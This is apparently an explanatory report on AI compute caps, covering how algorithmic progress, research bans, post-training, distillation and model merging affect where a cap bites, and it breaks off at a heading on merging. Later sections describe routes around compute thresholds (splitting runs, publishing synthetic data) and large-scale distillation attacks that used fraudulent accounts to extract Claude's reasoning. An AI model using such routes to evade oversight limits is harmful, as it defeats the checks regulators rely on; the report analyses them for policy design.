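Governments may be able to slow the algorithmic progress that forces them to lower a compute cap. The cap itself might slow it somewhat, because researchers discover and test new methods on the same chips they use to train models. Governments could also restrict the research by law, as the MIRI draft and the British draft propose.

### Gains that appear only at scale

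Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. Most changes made training less than twice as efficient, and the saving hardly seemed to vary with the size of the run. The transformer, however, needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a low standard of performance, and about 29 times less to reach a higher one. The team estimated by extrapolation that the saving would be 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for training a notable model in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold saving. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the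 team could account for.

If most progress works like this, developers under a cap would lose any efficiency gains that appear only above it. They might also never recognise valuable methods that look unremarkable in every experiment they can legally run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute restrictions may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The MIT team's largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they left out reasoning models and everything else since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared published models, had found that such scale effects contributed very little. MIRI's cap would also start at about 77 times the compute the MIT team extrapolated to, so developers would at first keep the transformer's full estimated advantage.

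*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. If so, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. If researchers' labour is also an input, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45%. Both figures follow largely from what is assumed about the inputs.

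### Cheap discoveries

Many discoveries took very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft exempts from monitoring, running at 40% of their rated speed, could repeat them in under two hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each research group had been limited to either eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2.

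He counted only published successes, so he missed failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The compute needed to develop an innovation is also growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take 10^24 FLOP to develop. Capping a group's total computation at that level might slow research noticeably.

The transformer's history is consistent with both studies. Its inventors needed little compute to show that it worked, but most of the benefit came later, when companies trained much larger models.

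Researchers might also make up for missing compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. A value above 1 means that labour can readily replace compute, and a value near 0 means that it can't. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they got 2.58 from one model. A second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both results rest on 27 observations and the assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, but a later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 found that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments.

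Even if the second model is right, a cap on individual runs might not slow research. In that model, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute of its largest model. Suppose the law cut the largest legal run from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 without limiting the company's chips. The same research compute would then be enough for 500 times as many full-scale experiments. To restrict research compute, a government would have to limit total compute, as Barnett's hypothetical caps do.

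A lasting cap could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate dependence on scale with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. But they suggest that today's methods may favour large runs because companies expected to keep buying more compute. Companies that expected never to exceed 10^24 FLOP would look for methods that work well below it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett considers such a shift plausible too. The evidence can't settle the point, because it comes from years when leading developers had plenty of compute. If they are right, the slowdown would fade, and researchers would be developing exactly the methods most useful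 to someone training in secret on a small cluster.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research directly instead of relying on the cap to slow it. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. That includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

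A Research Controls division would sort restricted topics into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. It could revise these categories as the field changed.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Inspectors who found a novel technique in such a run would treat it as evidence of restricted research. Companies would gain less from breaking the research ban, since they couldn't use a secret discovery in a large legal run. The rule would also help keep the cap effective, because new methods can't make legal runs more capable if those runs have to use methods that existed when the agreement began.

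Better training data might still make models trained under the cap more capable, unless the whitelist covers data as well as algorithms. Runs below 10^22 FLOP also need no approval. Someone with a secret method a hundred times as efficient as the approved ones could therefore stay just under that threshold, avoid inspection, and still match a run at the cap. Such a run would take about 18 days on 16 H100s.

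Officials would look for violations partly by tracking the people with the skills to commit them. Scher and colleagues think there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models, then estimated that top companies have about 5,000 researchers, since some companies don't publish lists of contributors. Only a few hundred people may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and MIRI concedes that a few researchers using ordinary computers could work on an alternative to today's methods.

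### The British offence

ControlAI's British draft would make it an offence to pursue the goal of having AI carry out a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". The definition of AI research and development covers choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, managing whole projects and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences aims, designs or methods that no person has specified or approved before each material stage.

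The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, the same as for trying to build superintelligence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer acted intentionally, but not that superintelligence was a likely result.

A team that made training ten times as efficient without AI help would not commit the offence in the British rule, but the MIRI draft restricts such work whether or not AI is used. A laboratory could also comply with the British rule by having someone approve each stage in advance. If that person approved hundreds of proposals a day, a court might have to decide whether the approval was real.

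### Objections to restricting research

Banning research into how to train better models conflicts with scientists' usual freedom to choose their questions. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a cap on compute would fail without such restrictions. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off will not find that comparison persuasive.

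A phrase like "materially advance toward ASI" gives researchers little guidance. If some methods show their value only at scale, neither researchers nor officials can always tell beforehand whether a project is restricted. Under MIRI's proposal, researchers could ask the Research Controls division to rule on doubtful cases, and national agencies would keep in touch with people in neighbouring fields and take reports of accidental discoveries. Researchers would get an answer, but officials could also widen the ban without negotiating a new treaty.

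Work that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, began as a safety technique, but Gundlach and colleagues list it among methods that enable new capabilities. Article VIII contains no general exemption for safety research, so a cautious official might ban the next such technique. MIRI mainly replies that a long halt would give researchers time to solve alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. It calls relying on AI systems to do that research quickly "an irresponsible gamble". The British draft could make such work a crime, because its definition includes autonomous work on testing AI systems and makes no exception for safety.

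### The *Progressive* case

American law already treats all data on making atomic weapons as secret from the moment it exists. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the data is restricted unless officials allow its publication. This "born secret" doctrine applies even to information that a private citizen works out independently.

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is unresolved. A treaty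 would not resolve it, because American courts place the Constitution above treaties.

A ban on AI research would probably be harder to enforce than secrecy about the hydrogen bomb. The government developed the bomb in secret, whereas companies and universities have published many of the methods behind modern AI. Someone who read about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* still could not build one without nuclear material. Someone who read about a much more efficient training method would need only chips, possibly few enough to escape monitoring. A single leak could therefore do more damage, which would give the government a stronger reason to suppress the information.

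### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figures were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. ControlAI's draft for Britain might ban such work even with supervision, because it would require someone to approve each material stage in advance.

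Other company figures also suggest rapid change. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, although that measures use rather than results.

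AI systems still seem to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. In a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, which is close to the position of a developer under a fixed cap. The condition is

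r × e × s > 1

Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth in research effort, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index, and s measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises capability. With r estimated at 1 and s at 6.5, e has to exceed about 15%. If the fourfold survey figure is right, e has averaged about 9% since February 2025, which is too low.

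The result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year and that research effort grows at the same rate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort still grows threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure.

AI models could speed up algorithmic progress by helping to develop new models that are better at AI research than they are. A compute cap that fell fast enough could break this loop by keeping new models from being better researchers than old ones. But officials need months to measure algorithmic progress, and if the loop were speeding up, progress in those months would be greater than they expected.

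The older models that the MIRI draft leaves in use could also do research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable enough for their research to advance superintelligence much, but warned that checking what a model is being used for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. If those models could do the work of thousands of researchers, tracking human researchers would give officials little idea of how much research was going on.

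## Counting fine-tuning and repeated training

After pre-training a model, developers usually fine-tune it and run reinforcement learning on it, and they often keep updating it after release. A cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs a rule for which of these computations to add together.

Under a per-run rule, officials compare the computation used in each training run with the limit separately. Under a per-model rule, they add up the computation from every run that changed the same model's parameters. Under a contribution rule, they also count other computation that helped produce the model, such as generating its training data.

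Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it ten times in a row, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run uses less than 10^24 FLOP, so the developer complies with a per-run limit set at that level. But the total reaches 10^24 after the eighth post-training run and 1.1 × 10^24 after the tenth, so the ninth run would be illegal if the same limit applied per model.

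### Separate limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The definition includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Developers often find good ones by training many trial versions.

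Officials would count a run's FLOP as the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft has no conversion table, but its formula for chip capacity weights operations by their number of bits. On that basis, a 32-bit operation would count as two and an 8-bit operation would still count as one. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore let a developer finish sooner, but it would not lower the count.

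The limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to "any training run", and the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to "any post-training run". Scher and colleagues intend the lower limit for models that predate the agreement, but their definition of post-training also covers new ones. A developer that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then used 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning would break the post-training limit, even though the total of 7 × 10^23 is less than the 9 × 10^23 it could lawfully use on pre-training alone.

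Neither the definitions nor Article IV, which sets the limits, includes a rule for adding post-training runs together. Read literally, they would let a company give gpt-oss-120B another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning by splitting it into eleven runs, each under 10^23 FLOP.

Inspectors could stop this by refusing to approve the runs, because they would see that each run started from the result of the last. Article VIII also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds.

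Officials might also argue that eleven runs planned together are one "computational process", since the draft already treats a search made up of many trials as a training run. The company's lawyers would reply that the definition mentions searches but not repeated post-training. The coalition's technical body could propose a clearer definition, ideally before the first dispute.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so inspectors could not refuse them. About a hundred runs just under that level add up to 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed would finish each run in about seven hours and all of them in a month. Monitors at the data centre might well notice the pattern, but each run would comply with Article IV.

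### How the EU adds runs together

The EU AI Act attaches duties to a model's cumulative training compute, so EU regulators already have to add training runs together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts this compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

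The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release. Renaming a later version would therefore not reset the count. A company that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must still track its total compute, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has passed or will pass the threshold. However, the Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a company might argue in court that updates made after deployment don't count.

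The Commission uses a contribution rule to decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. Developers have to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any they used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. For less powerful models, the Commission uses something closer to a per-model rule and counts only the compute that directly updated the parameters.

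Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, this would let a developer avoid counting that compute by publishing its synthetic data just before training. Developers may also leave out compute used for safety tests, for training reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning) and for research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans".

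Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable for a reporting threshold but loose for a cap. A developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP could in good faith report 8.5 × 10^23. To be sure nobody had exceeded 10^24, officials would have to investigate every reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^23.

### The one-third test

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

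A third of the example base model's training compute is 2 × 10^23 FLOP. An outside company that did all ten post-training runs would pass that level in the fifth, assuming the Commission added its runs together. If ten companies did one run each, none of them would pass it, so none would count as the provider of the final model, even though that model would have taken 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models it classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that knew nothing about the training of the example's base model would therefore become a provider after a single run, because 5 × 10^22 FLOP is more than 3.3 × 10^22.

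The Commission chose a proportional test because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. The test is sensible for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would be perverse as a limit on further training, because the models closest to the cap would get the largest allowances.

The European Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines. Its consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the level at which a model counts as general-purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines use 10^23. In April 2026 the Commission's *General FAQ* still described the one-third test.

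### Counting everything that contributed

Aguirre proposes a much broader rule in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. A model output's "compute causal graph" includes every earlier digital computation whose result, if changed, could have changed the output. Officials would assume a connection unless they had a clear reason to rule one out.

A model's training compute is then the sum of all computation in its causal graph. For a fine-tuned model, this includes training the base model, preparing the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning itself. If another AI system wrote some of that data, its training also counts, as does the training of any system that supplied its training data. The chain stops only where a person significantly changed the input.

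Aguirre presents this as a way to define the true total, and regulators would also need workable approximations. For a single model trained on text written by people, the total is the figure that developers already report. But recent web pages include a lot of text written by chatbots. If GPT-4 wrote one of those pages and nobody edited it, a literal count would include GPT-4's training, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is only 2% of Aguirre's limit of 10^27, but it would put almost any new language model over a limit of 10^24. The EU avoids this problem by exempting public synthetic data.

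*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses before the model is finished, except for openly available resources and work that purely reduces risk. The aim is a rule that developers cannot easily game, that does not discourage safety work, and that different countries can apply consistently.

The exemption for safety work matters more under a cap than under a reporting rule. Without it, a developer with 5 × 10^22 FLOP left under its cap might have to choose between teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests and making it better at programming. The EU exempts safety tests but counts any safety training that changes the model's parameters. A wider exemption would give developers a reason to describe ordinary post-training as risk reduction.

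The exception for open resources would be riskier under a cap. If it covers open models, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and publish it, a second could add another 9 × 10^23 and publish the result, and a third could do the same. The final model would have received 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training, although each company counted only its own share. Casper and colleagues make a six-month exception to this for a developer's own open releases, presumably so that a company can't publish a model and immediately stop counting it, but three companies could still take turns.

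### Reinforcement learning and failed runs

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on only 10, the writing takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

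So if the parameter updates in a run took 5 × 10^22 FLOP, writing the answers would take about 1.7 × 10^23 more. The updates alone would be half of MIRI's post-training limit, but the total would be more than twice it. MIRI's definition covers the whole process of optimising the parameters, which in reinforcement learning presumably includes writing the answers. However, a developer could have the model write all the answers on Monday and fine-tune it on the best ones on Tuesday. Monday's work wouldn't change any parameters, so it might not count as part of any training run.

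To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose each of the ten post-training runs in the example also needed 10^22 FLOP to generate private data. Suppose the developer had also spent 3 × 10^23 FLOP earlier on a different base model, which it scrapped.

| Rule | What officials count | Count | Run that breaks a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run | The largest single run | 6 × 10^23 | None |
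| Per-model | The base model and ten post-training runs | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ninth post-training run |
| Contribution, without scrapped work | The same, plus private data | 1.2 × 10^24 | Seventh post-training run |
| Contribution, with scrapped work | The same, plus the scrapped model | 1.5 × 10^24 | Second post-training run |

The EU and Aguirre would not count the scrapped model if people had decided to abandon it and kept only what they learned from it. Casper and colleagues' broader principle would presumably count it.

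Counting failed training runs toward the cap makes it harder for developers to hide useful work by calling it research. It also penalizes bad luck, since a developer whose first attempt crashed would have to settle for a smaller model than a competitor whose first attempt worked. If the cap is meant to limit what models can do, there is little reason to treat those two developers differently.

Hyperparameter searches are a harder case, because the trials improve the final model even though the developer discards them. If researchers read the results and choose the settings, the EU's exemption for lessons learned by humans probably applies. If a program chooses the settings and starts the final run, no human has learned anything, so the trials arguably count. Aguirre's rule similarly excludes trials only if a person decided to discard them. A company could exploit either rule by paying someone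 to approve the program's choices, and it could get around the British draft's ban on autonomous AI research in much the same way.

### Branches and older models

The example assumes that each post-training run builds on the previous one. If the developer instead started from the base model each time, it would have ten specialised models with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training each. A per-model rule should allow all ten, because training one for medicine adds nothing to the one for law. The Commission's broad idea of a model's life could treat them all as one model, although only some of the computation contributed to the capabilities of each. A cap would need to count the computation for each branch separately, and combine the counts only if the developer combined the models.

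Lowering the cap makes the choice of rule more important. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP fell threefold in a year, the base model's 6 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed the new limit even before counting any fine-tuning. A per-model rule would then bar anyone from updating the model again, even to fix a security flaw, while a per-run rule would let the developer continue adding 5 × 10^22 FLOP at a time.

MIRI's separate post-training limit would allow such repairs, but as worded, it appears to renew with every run. A lifetime limit would be safer. The law could, for example, permit a total of 10^23 FLOP of further training for each model already over the cap, however many runs the developer divided it into.

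### What records each rule needs

To enforce a per-run rule, officials need to know when a run starts and stops and how many operations it uses. The EU guidelines let a developer calculate the number of operations either from its chip use or from the model's size and the amount of training data. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also examine the code and data for larger runs, though mainly to check what the developer was doing.

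A per-model rule would also require each model to have a record of the model it came from, who trained that earlier model and how much compute they used. The record would have to stay with the files when someone copied or sold them. The EU can use a substitute number when a figure is missing, but under a cap, a company that could not find out how much compute its base model had taken would not know whether it was allowed to train it any further.

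Under a contribution rule, developers would also have to keep logs of data generation and experiments, and evidence of who decided to discard each trial. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemised reports, which would let officials recalculate a total if they disagreed about whether an item should count.

Companies that rent out chips can supply some of the evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a customer's total compute use sets an upper bound on any single job, even if the provider knows nothing else about it. A customer that used 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year cannot have completed a run of 10^24 on that provider's chips. But if the customer started with a model that someone else had trained using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the combined total could be 1.4 × 10^24, and the provider's records would not show it.

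## Counting distilled and merged models

A fine-tuned model starts from an older model's parameters, so officials who identify the older model can add its training compute to the fine-tuned model's total. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student can gain the teacher's capabilities without reusing any of its parameters. In merging, a developer combines the parameters of several trained models into one, which takes almost no computation. Both methods can give a new model abilities that originally took far more compute to produce.

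### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from text in which each position has one correct next token. In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. The developer then adjusts the student to reduce

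loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns which wrong answers are nearly right as well as which answer is correct, so it gets more information from each word.

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full output probabilities, so they work from its text. They send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the method along with the result.

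*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists the compute used at each stage. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Calculating its probabilities for 1.7 trillion tokens took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and training three smaller students on them took a total of 3 × 10^22. Together, these last two steps used 12% as much compute as training the teacher. On multilingual tests, the students were competitive with models of similar size that had used up to ten times as much training compute.

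Those FLOP figures are half what the usual rule of thumb gives, apparently because the team counted each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting this way under a compute cap would let everyone do twice as much computation before reaching the limit.

Distillation saves compute mainly because the teacher already exists. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that ordinary training is generally better if a developer wants only one student and must also train the teacher. A treaty that bans new large models but leaves the old ones in use, as the MIRI draft does, provides a ready supply of teachers.

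The same study found that when the teacher already exists, a developer with a larger compute budget should use a larger share of it to generate the teacher's outputs and a smaller share to train the student. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the student's parameters would therefore miss more of the total as budgets grew.

### What students have gained

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six distilled models, which it had made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model using large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation, the model scored only 47%.

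If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training went through them twice, fine-tuning that student took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft.

Less than two weeks later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used far less data in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, although about seven points of the gain came from making it think for longer. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.

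If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the s1 run used about 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training the Qwen base model had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24, or 350,000 times as much. The experiment shows how little compute it takes to improve a model that is already over MIRI's cap, but not that a student trained from scratch could do as well.

Estimates of how much compute distillation generally saves vary widely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, cites distillation that reached the same performance with 60% less compute, and a small model, MiniMA, for which distillation cut compute about 50-fold.

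In these examples, the students approached their teachers without overtaking them. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but going beyond the current limits of AI may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If they are right, distillation under a cap would mostly spread existing abilities. That matters if the teacher is dangerous, but it would not by itself produce a superintelligence.

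### Copying on a large scale

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that in the same month OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts to copy their models.

The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba allegedly used to fine-tune three versions of Qwen. Anthropic also attributed more than 23 million exchanges over the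 same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the compute involved, but not of how much the students improved. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the collection totaled about 300 billion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on all of it once would take 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of what the MIRI draft allows for a single post-training run.

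The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the FBI support the accusers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy and say that the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training leaves out the true cost of the data it took from other models. Some details are unreliable. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models distilled in a campaign that they say ran until mid-2025, but GPT-5 was not released until August of that year.

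A FLOP count, like DeepSeek's cost figure, can be accurate for the work the company did itself but still mislead by leaving out work that someone else had already paid for.

### Whether to count the teacher

Suppose a developer has a teacher model trained before the ban with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-120B. The developer uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP to generate data with the teacher, then 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new student model from scratch.

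The new work alone comes to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of a 10^24 cap, but including the teacher's compute brings the total to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the cap.

The lower figure leaves out most of the computation behind the student's abilities. It also leaves the developer 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP to use on making the student better than its teacher, though under the MIRI draft the developer would have to split post-training into smaller runs. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning improved its distilled models significantly. The improved student could then teach a successor, and the count would start again from almost zero. Nobody knows how capable the models in such a chain could become, but repeating this process is a more plausible route to superintelligence than distillation alone.

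The higher figure has the opposite fault, because it makes the student's size irrelevant. A tiny model distilled from the same teacher to translate menus would also be counted as using at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would be as illegal as a student that could do AI research.

Aguirre's rule in *Keep the Future Human* counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. This rarely causes problems under his limit of 10^27 FLOP, since the example student would use about 0.5% of it. If the same rule were applied under MIRI's limit, any student whose teacher exceeded that limit would be illegal.

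A strict ancestry rule would also affect developers who never meant to copy anything, because chatbots wrote some of the web text they train on. To avoid this, developers would have to use text from before chatbots were common or prove that people wrote the newer text.

Even when the models used to train another model are known, there can be several of them. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train an earlier Kimi model. If any of that work carried over to K2.5, the compute counted for Inkling would have to include GPT-4o's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

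Aguirre's exception for text that a person has significantly changed works fairly well against bulk copying, because nobody could edit 151 million exchanges that heavily. But a few people could rewrite 1,000 solutions in a couple of months, and 1,000 were enough for s1.

### Partial counts and capability tests

One compromise is to count the teacher only if its outputs make up more than a certain share of the student's training data, such as 5%. That would spare most developers who pick up chatbot text by accident, but it would also miss s1. Even if s1's 1,000 solutions averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would be less than a millionth of the 18 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Quantity is a poor test because the quality of the teacher's answers matters so much.

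Officials might also struggle to measure the share. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes an OpenAI letter describing "multi-stage pipelines" that combine generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training. After that, it may be hard to tell which sentences came from the teacher.

A second compromise is to count part of the teacher's compute toward the student's total. In the example, counting 10% brings the total to 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal, but counting more than 13.6% would put it over the cap. Legislators have no experimental basis for choosing the right percentage. A fixed percentage would also be very strict for students of the largest models. If the teacher had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 10% of that alone would be 50 times the cap.

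Pistillo and Villalobos propose something closer to a multiplier, recommending that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when they count the compute of a model that reuses another. Officials would not need to know the teacher's training compute, which helps when the teacher belongs to a secretive company. But whether the example student is legal depends on the multiplier they choose. It is legal with a multiplier of 2.5, which corresponds to a 60% saving, but illegal with a multiplier of ten.

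| Counting rule | Count for the example student | Under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| New work only | 3.2 × 10^23 | Legal |
| New work plus 10% of the teacher | 8.2 × 10^23 | Legal |
| New work plus 20% of the teacher | 1.3 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| New work × 2.5 | 8 × 10^23 | Legal |
| New work × 10 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| New work plus the whole teacher | 5.3 × 10^24 | Illegal |

Officials could instead test what the student model can do. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a rule would cover a capable student model even if it used little compute, and it would also account for improvements in algorithms. Legislators removed the rule from the final version of the bill, which the governor vetoed.

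Officials can't test a student model's capabilities until it exists, which is the problem a compute cap is meant to avoid. The result would also depend on which tests they chose. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, a math exam, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it was much weaker overall.

The MIRI draft (Scher et al.) gives officials discretion instead of a formula. It counts data generation as one of the methods used to create frontier models, so the coalition could leave distillation from large teacher models off its list of approved methods. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if its abilities worried them.

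This would probably deal with the example student, whose training run is thirty times larger than the monitoring threshold. It would not deal with s1 or, on the estimate above, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, because both fine-tuning runs were small enough to need no approval. To deal with those students, the coalition would have to control how people use the teachers, which it can't do once the teachers' parameters are public.

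### What merging does

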